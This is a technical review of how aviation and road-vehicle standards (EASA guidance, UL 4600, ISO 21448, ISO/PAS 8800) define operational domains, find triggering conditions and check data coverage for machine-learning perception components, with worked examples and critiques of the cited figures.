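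Edge cases and feasible corner cases belong to the domain, so the model has to respond correctly to them. They need extra attention because a small further change takes the aircraft outside the domain. Kaakai and colleagues suggest monitoring for extreme values and using envelope protection, which stops the system from exceeding its limits.

Outliers also need to be rerouted. Developers should afterwards analyse the outliers that occur in service and check whether the domain should have included them. This is how they would find the missing requirement for freighters.

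The suggested safeguard against inliers is to compare inputs from dissimilar sources. If the pressure-based altitude is 2,000 feet and the satellite navigation altitude is 20,000, at least one is wrong. The comparison must use the readings from before any shared processing, because a scaling error that affects both sources equally would leave them in agreement.

The training data must contain no outliers, inliers or novelty data, because none of these are part of the component's intended function. Developers can remove outliers by applying the written limits, but this doesn't remove novelty data, which satisfy all the limits.

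### Why novelty data may escape detection

The novelty point in the example is at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, but the model outputs the response appropriate for Mach 0.225 at that altitude. Kaakai and colleagues attribute the mistake to air temperature, which the domain does not list. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft with the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a warm day.

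The mechanism is real, but the numbers can't be. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature $T$, so at a fixed airspeed

$$\frac{T_2}{T_1} = \left(\frac{M_1}{M_2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.225}\right)^2 \approx 1.78.$$

Standard air at 14,000 feet is about −13 °C, or 260 kelvin. Temperature alone could produce this shift only if the air were at roughly 190 °C. A day 28 degrees warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.285. But engines also produce less thrust in hot air, so two takeoffs with identical altitude and Mach readings can need different responses.

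That version of the example shows the difficulty more clearly. Let $x$ stand for the listed parameters and $z$ for the missing one, here temperature, and let $g(x, z)$ be the correct response. If the developers collected all their data at temperature $z_0$, a well-trained model $f$ has learned $f(x) \approx g(x, z_0)$. At another temperature $z_1$ its error is

$$f(x) - g(x, z_1) \approx g(x, z_0) - g(x, z_1).$$

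Collecting more data at $z_0$ or improving the training procedure will not reduce this error. A monitor that receives only $x$ cannot help either, because its input is the same on the hot day and the cold day, so its output must also be the same.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that a system cannot detect novelty data at runtime. If it could, they reason, the developers would already have included the relevant feature among the parameters, and the data would no longer be novelty data. They conclude that the main defence is a rigorous search for parameters during development.

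This argument holds for a monitor built from the written domain, because the monitor will also miss whatever the developers overlooked in the domain. It goes a little too far as a general claim, because developers list only the features they know to be relevant, and they could detect others. For example, airliners already measure the outside air temperature, so a monitor could easily have used it if anyone had thought to include it.

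A camera image of a runway with unfamiliar paint shows the paint whether or not the domain mentions it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might therefore react to something that nobody listed. A later section covers how well such detectors work.

The system can sometimes detect the effects of novelty data instead. If the model's response is outside the plausible range, an output monitor can block it and switch to another function. This would fail in the takeoff example because a response that suits Mach 0.225 is within the plausible range.

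The FAA's terminology raises a related difficulty. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA counts a model's output as intended behaviour when the input is inside its ODD and as unintended behaviour when it is outside. Taken literally, this makes a wrong response to novelty data intended behaviour. Tests could still expose the error, but only if they happened to include the relevant conditions, such as a hot day.

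### Formalisation and coverage

Kaakai and colleagues did not test whether their categories help developers find failures. They wrote that validation would depend largely on whether the committee agreed and, eventually, whether regulators endorsed the work. Companies were also trying the method on practical uses, including collision avoidance and spacing aircraft on approach.

They left the categories themselves without a formal treatment, which would make it possible to check that the categories together cover the whole domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, have since formalised the domain, though not the six categories. Their method builds a domain from recorded operating conditions. Each record $i$ has an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance.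 The affinity of a new point to the whole domain is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A point with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two nearby records, and practically none to the others, scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. It is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold set in advance. Developers can also supply points they know are outside the domain. If one of these points scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the records around it until its score is low enough.

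Novelty data remain a problem for this method. Christensen and colleagues require that no point appear among both the inside and outside examples, and they leave any conflict to the developers' data management. With temperature missing from the records, a takeoff inside the domain on a cold day and the same takeoff outside it on a hot day would create such a conflict, because the two would look identical. The conflict could alert the developers to the missing parameter, but only if someone had recorded the hot takeoff and marked it as outside.

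In 2023 aviation also had no standard process for developing a constituent's domain, validating it, and verifying that the data cover it. Kaakai and colleagues promised to present one in a later paper. In 2026 Stefani and colleagues still found no standard method for verifying coverage and proposed their own, which a later section examines.

Constituents that contain several models are another open problem. Each model may have a different domain, so the same input can be nominal for one model and an outlier for another. Engineers need a rule for combining the models' outputs or choosing between them, and they have to consider hazards that arise only from how the models interact.

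## What does UL 4600 ask about the domain of a learned component?

UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, lists the topics that developers' safety case must address and gives an assessor criteria for judging it. It leaves the development process to them, whereas the aviation guidance describes how to define a component's domain, collect data to match it and monitor the component in service. The standard deals mainly with self-driving cars and trucks, though UL's *Intent and key principles* also mentions mining and farm machinery and light drones. The third edition came out on 17 March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and was still current in June 2026.

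### How the standard works

Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for developers to consider. These range from mandatory to recommended, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains. For instance, one highly recommended element is to add up the risks from all hazards as well as judge each hazard separately. Developers may skip a topic that doesn't apply to their product. The standard does not prescribe a design or a particular test.

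UL 4600 also sets no acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "safe" in UL 4600 means having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it. (Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was a principal contributor to the standard.) Developers therefore decide what risk is acceptable for their own product and have to defend the choice, so two conforming vehicles could carry quite different risks. An independent assessor audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, but may work for the same company as the developers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

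### What the domain leaves unsaid

The ODD in UL 4600 applies to the "item", which is the vehicle and any infrastructure and services that its safety depends on. Unlike EASA's guidance, the standard does not build on a separate domain for each learned component, though developers could write one as part of their argument. UL intended the standard's terms to be compatible with those of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that the next section covers. ISO 21448 defines an ODD essentially as SAE does.

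The standard's scope statement (UL, 2023) adds that developers must not assume structure, such as lane markings, will be present. If the vehicle needs structure, the safety case has to explicitly rule out operation without it. One of UL's examples is the first car to enter a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales but no markings or attendants.

Under this rule, an assessor of the runway detector would treat runways without the painted stripes as part of the domain until the developers excluded them. The rule only helps if somebody thinks of the stripes, so the standard has long lists of prompts. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) had published a similar list in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* and warned that no such list was likely to be complete. UL describes its own prompts as non-exhaustive.

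Developers who exclude a condition must argue that the exclusion is safe. Suppose they exclude unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps can keep the vehicle off most of them, but the argument must also cover a road that has temporarily lost its markings during repaving and still carries traffic. If they exclude snow, the vehicle may still encounter it because the forecast was wrong. In UL's example, the developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. They also offer evidence that snow is rare enough there for the added risk from such stops to be acceptable.

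That last step needs more care than the example suggests, because snow affects the whole fleet at once. Even if stops are rare per mile, they could block many streets in the same hour. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, including one after a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. They also describe 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported interference by robotaxis.

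Koopman and Widen would also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A human pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits, and a sudden downpour can put it outside its domain. They think it is harder for the vehicle to recognise that it has left the domain than to stop safely afterwards. The snow example suggests that UL 4600 already requires much of what they want, but their wording would make it harder for a developer to exclude everything outside the ODD from the safety argument.

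### What the data must cover

UL 4600 has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined them in the draft that went to a vote in 2019. To support a claim that perception works acceptably, that draft required developers to report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. They could add any other measures they considered relevant.

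The scope statement requires the argument to cover inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training and validation data. The argument must also cover misleading sensor readings, which a robust model would have to tolerate, and updates over the product's life. Updating a learned component often means retraining it, and test results for the old model are then only weak evidence about the new one.

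The ODD is the obvious standard for judging whether training data are incomplete. If the domain includes rain, the developers have to argue that their data include enough rain. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain and no construction zones. A check for those two conditions would probably have brought raincoats and work vests into the data, even though few people would list yellow clothing as an operating condition. One of the better reasons to organise data by conditions in the world is that data collected for a listed condition can include features nobody listed.

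UL 4600 defines the domain by attributes of the world rather than by an input distribution, and in effect asks for an argument that the data cover those attributes. The frequency of different conditions still matters, because risk combines the probability of a loss with its severity, but developers address it through claims that they make and support. Fleets in Phoenix and Pittsburgh could have the same written ODD, with snow excluded, but need very different arguments about snow because it is much more common in Pittsburgh.

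### Safety performance indicators

A claim about snow can be wrong from the start, or become wrong as the climate or the fleet's territory changes. UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect such errors. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a specific claim in the safety case. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the case assumes at most one stop for snow per 200,000 miles. If the fleet records eight such stops in its first 400,000 miles, the assumption looks wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developers have to revise the argument or the vehicle.

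SPIs are harder to construct for a learned component because nobody labels the images it processes in service. Later detections can sometimes reveal earlier misses. If a vehicle first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres on a straight, clear street, the detector probably missed the same person at 60 metres. The share of late detections could serve as an SPI for the claim about missed objects, but it would underestimate how often the detector misses objects because it excludes pedestrians the vehicle never detects.

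According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 presumes that a vehicle's risk is acceptable by the time of release. UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty about this then, and uses SPIs and field feedback to deal with hazards that appear later. They expect such hazards because of an argument about rare events that Koopman has been making since 2018.

### Many kinds of surprise

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cases. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The developers then drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they find.

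In the first case, they see each kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. In the second, they see about 1,000 surprises, almost all of different kinds, but these make up only 1% of the kinds that exist. After they fix these, the vehicle still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

More generally, if surprises of kind $i$ occur independently at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile and every fix works, the expected rate that remains after $n$ test miles is

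$$R(n) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i n},$$

where $e^{-\lambda_i n}$ is the chance that kind $i$ has not yet occurred. In Koopman's second case, halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles.

Whether real roads resemble the second case is an empirical question, and the title of Koopman's slide has a question mark. The answer depends partly on how surprises are divided into kinds. The calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind, but training on yellow raincoats may also fix the problem with yellow vests. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that developers can get further by generalising from what they have observed to classes of unusual situations.

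Fixes can also fail. Koopman's more recent essay cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. At a stop sign on a fixed post, a car should stop, let any pedestrian cross and then go, even if the pedestrian was resting a hand on the post. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so checking for each one separately would reveal no gap.

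Developers can get some evidence about which case they are in from the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of observed surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once. This share is about 990 out of 1,000, or 99%, in Koopman's second case and close to zero in the first. It would make a useful SPI, provided the engineers sort surprises into kinds consistently.

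### What a sample leaves out

Christensen and colleagues' method would have this problem because it builds a domain from recorded operating conditions. In Koopman's second case, the records would lack about 99% of the kinds of surprise. Some of the missing kinds would differ from every record in a parameter that the developers had measured, so the method would place them outside the domain and a monitor could detect them. Others would look ordinary in every measured parameter, so the method would count them as inside.

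Koopman uses a lottery to explain why more data of the same sort may not help. The odds of a Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets will almost always miss it, even though the jackpot is part of the distribution the tickets came from. Test data from the same source will usually miss it too, so a model can do well on the test without having encountered the event that matters most.

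A random sample can still measure the total rate of surprises quite well. If operating conditions stay the same, a thousand surprises in a billion miles give that rate to within a few per cent. But the sample does not identify most of the surprises the vehicle could meet. The data could therefore support a claim that the vehicle meets one surprise per million miles without covering the domain.

Koopman concludes that a vehicle needs a way to detect surprises. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), the vehicle then reduces its risk and calls a person for help. Koopman uses "edge case" for anything that training has insufficiently addressed, whereas the aviation committee uses it only for points on the boundary of a domain. The person can also be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active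 signals. The assistant said no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus.

### Dividing the domain

A broad domain also causes trouble when developers can calculate what safety requires, because they have to allow for its worst conditions everywhere. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show this with the gap a car must keep from the car in front. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the gap has to be at least

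$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its greatest possible acceleration during that time. The rear car can brake at a rate of at least $b_r$, and the front car at no more than $b_f$. (A further term applies in some cases where the rear car has the better brakes.)

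At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car with good grip needs a gap of about 40 metres behind another car with good grip. If the rear car may be on ice, and the front car may have exceptional brakes and a dry road, the gap must be 727 metres. With a single domain that included both situations, the rear car would have to keep the 727-metre gap even on a dry summer day.

Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the domain into micro-ODDs, each with narrow bounds on conditions such as grip and slope. Developers can prove that a gap is sufficient within each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has selected the right micro-ODD. It can select cautiously, for example by switching to a very low speed when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. In "defensive" regions outside the whole ODD, the vehicle would usually stop.

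The proof depends on known physics, and nothing comparable exists for a runway detector. A vehicle may also need a learned component to select the micro-ODD, for instance to recognise ice, which brings back some of the original difficulty. Koopman and colleagues say dividing the ODD is useful only if the vehicle can observe the difference or estimate it well enough.

Developers of a learned component can still divide the domain this way and measure the error rate separately in each part. The overall error rate is a weighted average of these rates, so if each is below some limit, the overall rate is too, however often each part occurs. A gusty day that sends more aircraft to the edge of the approach cone could not then push the runway detector's error rate above the limit. However, every part needs enough test data, including the parts that rarely occur in operation. The inputs can also shift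 within a part, for example towards runways with unusual paint, and the measured error rate would then no longer apply.

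## How do road-vehicle standards find the conditions that make a learned component fail?

Dividing a domain into parts helps only if the divisions match the conditions that make the model fail, and developers often don't know those conditions. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 describes how to search for them. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but can't handle some situation. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, applies the same thinking to machine learning and its data.

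### Harm without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug, on the assumption that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers cases where that assumption is false. A camera system with no fault can still overlook a pedestrian or react badly to a small change in its input, and ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, but the 2022 edition still applies.

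ISO calls the underlying weaknesses functional insufficiencies, and they can lie in the specification or in the performance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of a specification insufficiency, in which a car passes a row of parked vehicles. The specification omits the hidden areas behind those vehicles, so the car does not anticipate that someone may step out. A performance insufficiency is a failure to do what the specification requires, as when a detector that should find all stop signs misses some in glare.

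An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that a triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the example of the parked vehicles, the triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area.

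Insufficiencies of specification and of performance are hard to separate in a learned component, because the training data define much of what the component should do. If no training image shows a worn sign, a failure to recognize one could be blamed on either the specification or the model's performance. In both cases, the first remedy is to add the missing images.

### From low sun to a late brake

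Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. The sign's paint has faded, and the low sun makes it almost as bright as the sky behind it. The detector's training images included worn signs and low sun, but rarely in the same image.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies ISO's chain of cause and effect to neural networks. In the paper's terms, the gap in the training data is a "safety concern", the source of a functional insufficiency, which here is the detector's inability to recognise washed-out signs. Low sun on a worn sign is the triggering condition, and it leads to an "output insufficiency", a run of frames in which the detector reports no sign. The car then brakes late, which is the hazardous behaviour.

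The braking needed to stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$ is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

If the detector finds the sign at 80 metres, the car needs only 1.2 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 25 metres it needs 3.9 m/s². At 12 metres it needs 8 m/s², close to what good tyres can manage on a dry road, and the driver behind may not stop in time. (These figures ignore the delay before the brakes act.)

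A wrong output does not always lead to harm. Abrecht and colleagues note that if a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Engineers therefore have to trace an error's effects through the rest of the vehicle before they can call it hazardous. They can also keep an error from causing harm in several ways. More images of faded signs would address the insufficiency itself, while a map of stop signs would compensate for the missed detection. ISO's measures also include handing control to the driver and restricting the function, for example by not using it when the sun is low.

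### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts the scenarios in a vehicle's domain by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reproduces the four numbered areas: known and harmless (1), known and hazardous (2), unknown and hazardous (3), and unknown and harmless (4). The goal is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3.

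The worn sign starts in area 3 and moves to area 2 when a test drive reveals the missed detection. If the developers then add training images and new tests show that the car stops in time, the sign moves to area 1.

Engineers can test each hazardous scenario in area 2 because they have a list of them. For area 3, they have at best an estimate of how often unlisted hazardous scenarios occur, usually from long test drives. They can measure that rate fairly well even if the fleet never encounters most of the scenarios that contribute to it, as Koopman argued about rare surprises.

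Engineers don't entirely agree on what "unknown" means. The safety engineer Kaushik Madala says in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles* that it means what the vehicle doesn't know. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use it in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* for situations that engineers have not tested. The second reading fits the standard better, because a scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when engineers learn about it, without any change to the vehicle. But Madala is right that an engineer's knowledge does not automatically reach the model. Madala also finds that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross highways, although about 18% of US pedestrian deaths occur on freeways and highways.

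### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as complementing ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Some components don't need all three. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the model doesn't involve complex sensors.

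The document sets out a safety lifecycle in which developers begin an assurance argument and write safety requirements for the AI system, then prepare data, build the model, verify it, and validate it inside the vehicle. They return to earlier steps when later ones reveal a problem. The requirements draw on what the vehicle needs from the component, the definition of the component's input space, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear in operation.

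If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must identify this limitation and report it to the engineers responsible for the larger system. The known weak regions therefore give the component something like its own domain, although the document does not use EASA's two-level scheme.

Data sets have their own lifecycle, in which developers analyse each set for gaps that could violate a safety requirement, write data requirements to close those gaps, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a review that checks this tracing and whether each data requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable.

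According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for level 3 systems. The objection is serious because a component can meet its error-rate target and still be unsafe if the target is wrong.

### A stop-sign detector for British roads

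BSI commissioned a worked example from Richard Hawkins of the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle. The detector first prepares the camera image and may reject one that is too dark or noisy. It then draws boxes around possible signs and classifies the contents of each box.

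Hawkins defines a "semantic" input space, which is the vehicle's ODD in the format of ISO 34503, and a "syntactic" input space, which covers properties of the image such as size and resolution. Aviation's constituent ODD puts much the same information in a single list.

The safety requirements start from a limit on the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Taking account of braking distance and the camera's frame rate, Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector:

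- It must find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These limits depend heavily on what the rest of the vehicle does. At 30 frames per second (an assumed rate), a 1% rate of false reports would produce 18 a minute, so the vehicle must wait until several frames give the same result before it brakes. But if the 95% figure is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. Low sun on a worn sign could easily cause such a miss, because it affects every frame as the vehicle approaches.

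Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. The score must be at least 0.90, and the developers have to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. The detector must also reach this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

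The data requirements follow from these conditions:

| Data requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Collected about 52,000 images in Germany and removed irrelevant signs |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
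| Every kind of sign has the same number of images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Added synthetic images where heavy rain was too rare |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Removing German signs from the data does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. The last requirement is also hard to meet. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the German images contain 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Many combinations are not viable, but the developers would still need a rule for which ones to leave out.

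The developers trained the detector starting from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck. They produced many candidates and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports. People who had not worked on the model then assembled the verification images. They added extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light.

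Fog was a particular concern with this camera, so the developers added increasing amounts of artificial haze. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. To use this result, engineers would have to work out the visibility in metres that this setting represents. Hawkins mentions that findings like this could lead to a limit on the fog in which the whole system may operate, so a test of the model could change the vehicle's ODD.

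The results of each stage become evidence in the assurance argument, which links the requirements, data checks, record of design decisions and verification tests to the claim that the detector is safe enough. An assessor who doubted the claim about fog could trace it back to the haze test and question whether artificial haze is realistic.

### Conditions that nobody would list

Hawkins's list includes fog because people know that it hides signs. Some of a neural network's triggering conditions are similarly well known, and an experienced driver could suggest many of them. Others have no everyday name. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey, a condition that an engineer listing hazards for an animal detector would be unlikely to include.

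There are too many combinations of pixels to list. Abrecht and colleagues add that a small change to an image may alter the output without changing what a person would say the image shows.

Gaps in the training data pose a different problem, because the condition may be ordinary. A road sign that was absent from training can be a triggering condition even if it is clean, upright and in perfect light. The fault lies in how the data was collected, so someone looking only at the road would see nothing unusual.

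Triggering conditions are also specific to each trained model. Two networks with the same test score can fail on different inputs, so the conditions found for one are only candidates to test on the other.

### Methods for finding them

The simplest method is to divide the test results by condition. Madala observes that a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy may do much worse for some kinds of clothing or some age groups. This method works only for conditions that someone has recorded for each image. To find other conditions, developers have to change the inputs or generate new ones.

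Sahu and Carlan (2024) describe a repeated search of this kind in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, published in a journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. They look for something missing from the test data, add it, and check whether performance drops. They tried this on a stop-sign classifier, using a public set of German traffic signs. The test set had no snow, and when they added artificial snow, the share of stop signs the classifier missed rose from 3.33% on the original images to 32.6%.

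Sahu and Carlan also generated images that produced combinations of activity inside the network that the test images had not produced. The classifier missed 98.33% of the stop signs in those images. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the images may not resemble anything a camera would record. They advise checking whether failures from artificial attacks on the images could occur in the ODD.

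Their second case was a network that marks railway track and other objects in images from the front of a train. Its score was the overlap between the marked and correct areas, divided by the total area they covered together and averaged over the kinds of object. On 1,000 test images, it scored 57.68%. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but this 99.7% coverage applied only to the labels that had been chosen, and the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Adding artificial fog to every image lowered the score to 43.87%, and adding random noise of the sort a poor sensor might produce lowered it to below 5%.

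Hodge and colleagues used language models to propose test scenarios for a simulated robot, not a road vehicle. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote a layout with a short description, and a second criticised it. The simulator then ran the layout, and the results guided the next proposals. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two random sets of the same size, running each layout 50 times.

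The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the language model's layouts. Each layout came with a description, so Hodge and colleagues could look for common themes among the worst ones. They identified dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point as a triggering condition. One such layout caused 144 collisions in 50 runs.

The comparison probably favors the language model. Its layouts usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random methods varied both numbers. Random layouts that always had the maximum would have been a fairer baseline. The language model's layouts also covered less of the space, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using it alongside random generation. Its description of a layout gives the intended difficulty, which may not be what made the robot fail. Engineers could check by removing the cluster and running the same layout again.

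Once engineers suspect that a condition makes a component fail, they have to test whether it does. Patel and Jung studied this for a car detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Their detector combined four networks and discarded detections on which the networks were too uncertain. They set the uncertainty cut-off under one condition, such as clear weather, so that on average the share of retained detections that were wrong stayed below a limit. They then applied the same cut-off under another condition, such as rain.

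With each frame counted as independent, the share often exceeded a loose limit of 10% at long distance and in rain. At a stricter limit of 1%, some cut-offs still passed under the new condition, but only by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so the rain result does not establish that rain was the cause.

Frames from the same recording are not independent, however. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, the data could not settle whether the detector met the 1% limit. For a limit $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of a wrong conclusion, the number of independent recordings must be at least

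$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

even if none of them contains an error. At a limit of 1%, this gives 299 recordings to choose the cut-off ($\delta$ = 0.05) and another 368 to test it ($\delta$ = 0.025), for each condition. One of the two public data sets had 150 recordings for evaluation, of which 24 showed rain in daylight.

Developers can show that a condition is dangerous with a few recordings full of errors, but they need hundreds of clean recordings to show that one is harmless. They can therefore search for many triggering conditions but rule out only a few of them this way.

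### Two directions of search

ISO 21448 tends to work backwards from hazardous behaviour to the condition that triggered it, whereas EASA's guidance starts from the domain and calls for data to match it. Rabe argues in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that ISO 21448's repeated search for triggering events lacks explicit support for managing data sets. Rabe uses EASA's objectives to provide that support.

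Either approach can miss a condition that causes failures. Developers who start from the runway detector's domain may never think of the painted stripes. Those who start from its failures could find the stripes by checking what the missed runways had in common, but only if their tests included some runways with other markings.

The methods work best together. The railway team could see from its list of labels what it had covered, and the fog test showed that the list was missing a label. In aviation's terms, the foggy images were close to novelty data. A triggering condition found this way can become a new parameter, a new data requirement or a new limit on operation. ISO/PAS 8800 already works in both directions to some extent, since Hawkins derives data requirements from the ODD and then uses the haze test to question the ODD.

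### Misuse and attack

ISO 21448 covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee. The 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which leaves the driver less able to correct it. Letting go of the wheel in the mistaken belief that the automation is on is direct misuse. Not paying attention while a level 2 system steers is indirect misuse, because the system's next error may go uncorrected. Developers have to consider both, and could respond with clearer displays or a camera that checks the driver's attention.

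The standard excludes what ISO calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The draft's example is a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for the driver's hands. The boundary is debatable, since a manufacturer can foresee this trick once drivers have started using it.

A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) uses it to assess attackers who feed a perception system misleading but plausible inputs. Neural networks make this division between standards hard to maintain. Abrecht and colleagues treat a pattern that someone has placed in the scene to hide a stop sign from the detector as a triggering condition, just like a patch of glare. In both cases the car misses the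 sign and brakes late, but engineers can use weather records to estimate how often low sun occurs, and they have no such record of how often someone will try to deceive the car.

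## How can a data set be shown to cover the domain?

Hawkins requires the traffic-sign images to include every viable combination of conditions, which serves completeness, and equal numbers of every kind of sign. The second requirement conflicts with representativeness, because real roads have far more speed-limit signs than wildlife warnings.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper*) calls for both properties in the training, validation and test data. EASA considers them a prerequisite for good performance on new inputs and for generalisation bounds. Developers need different tests for each property, and improving one often makes the other worse.

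### Why the two properties conflict

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in 5,000 of the images a runway detector receives shows a wet runway with the sun low behind it, and that the detector misses the runway in 20% of these. A test set of 50,000 images with the same mix of conditions as in operation would contain about ten of them. The detector would have an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Even if it missed two, the failures would add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall error rate, too little for anyone to notice.

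The developers could instead include 2,000 such images, or 4% of the test set, and measure the 20% error rate to within about two percentage points. But these images would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate, 200 times as much as in operation.

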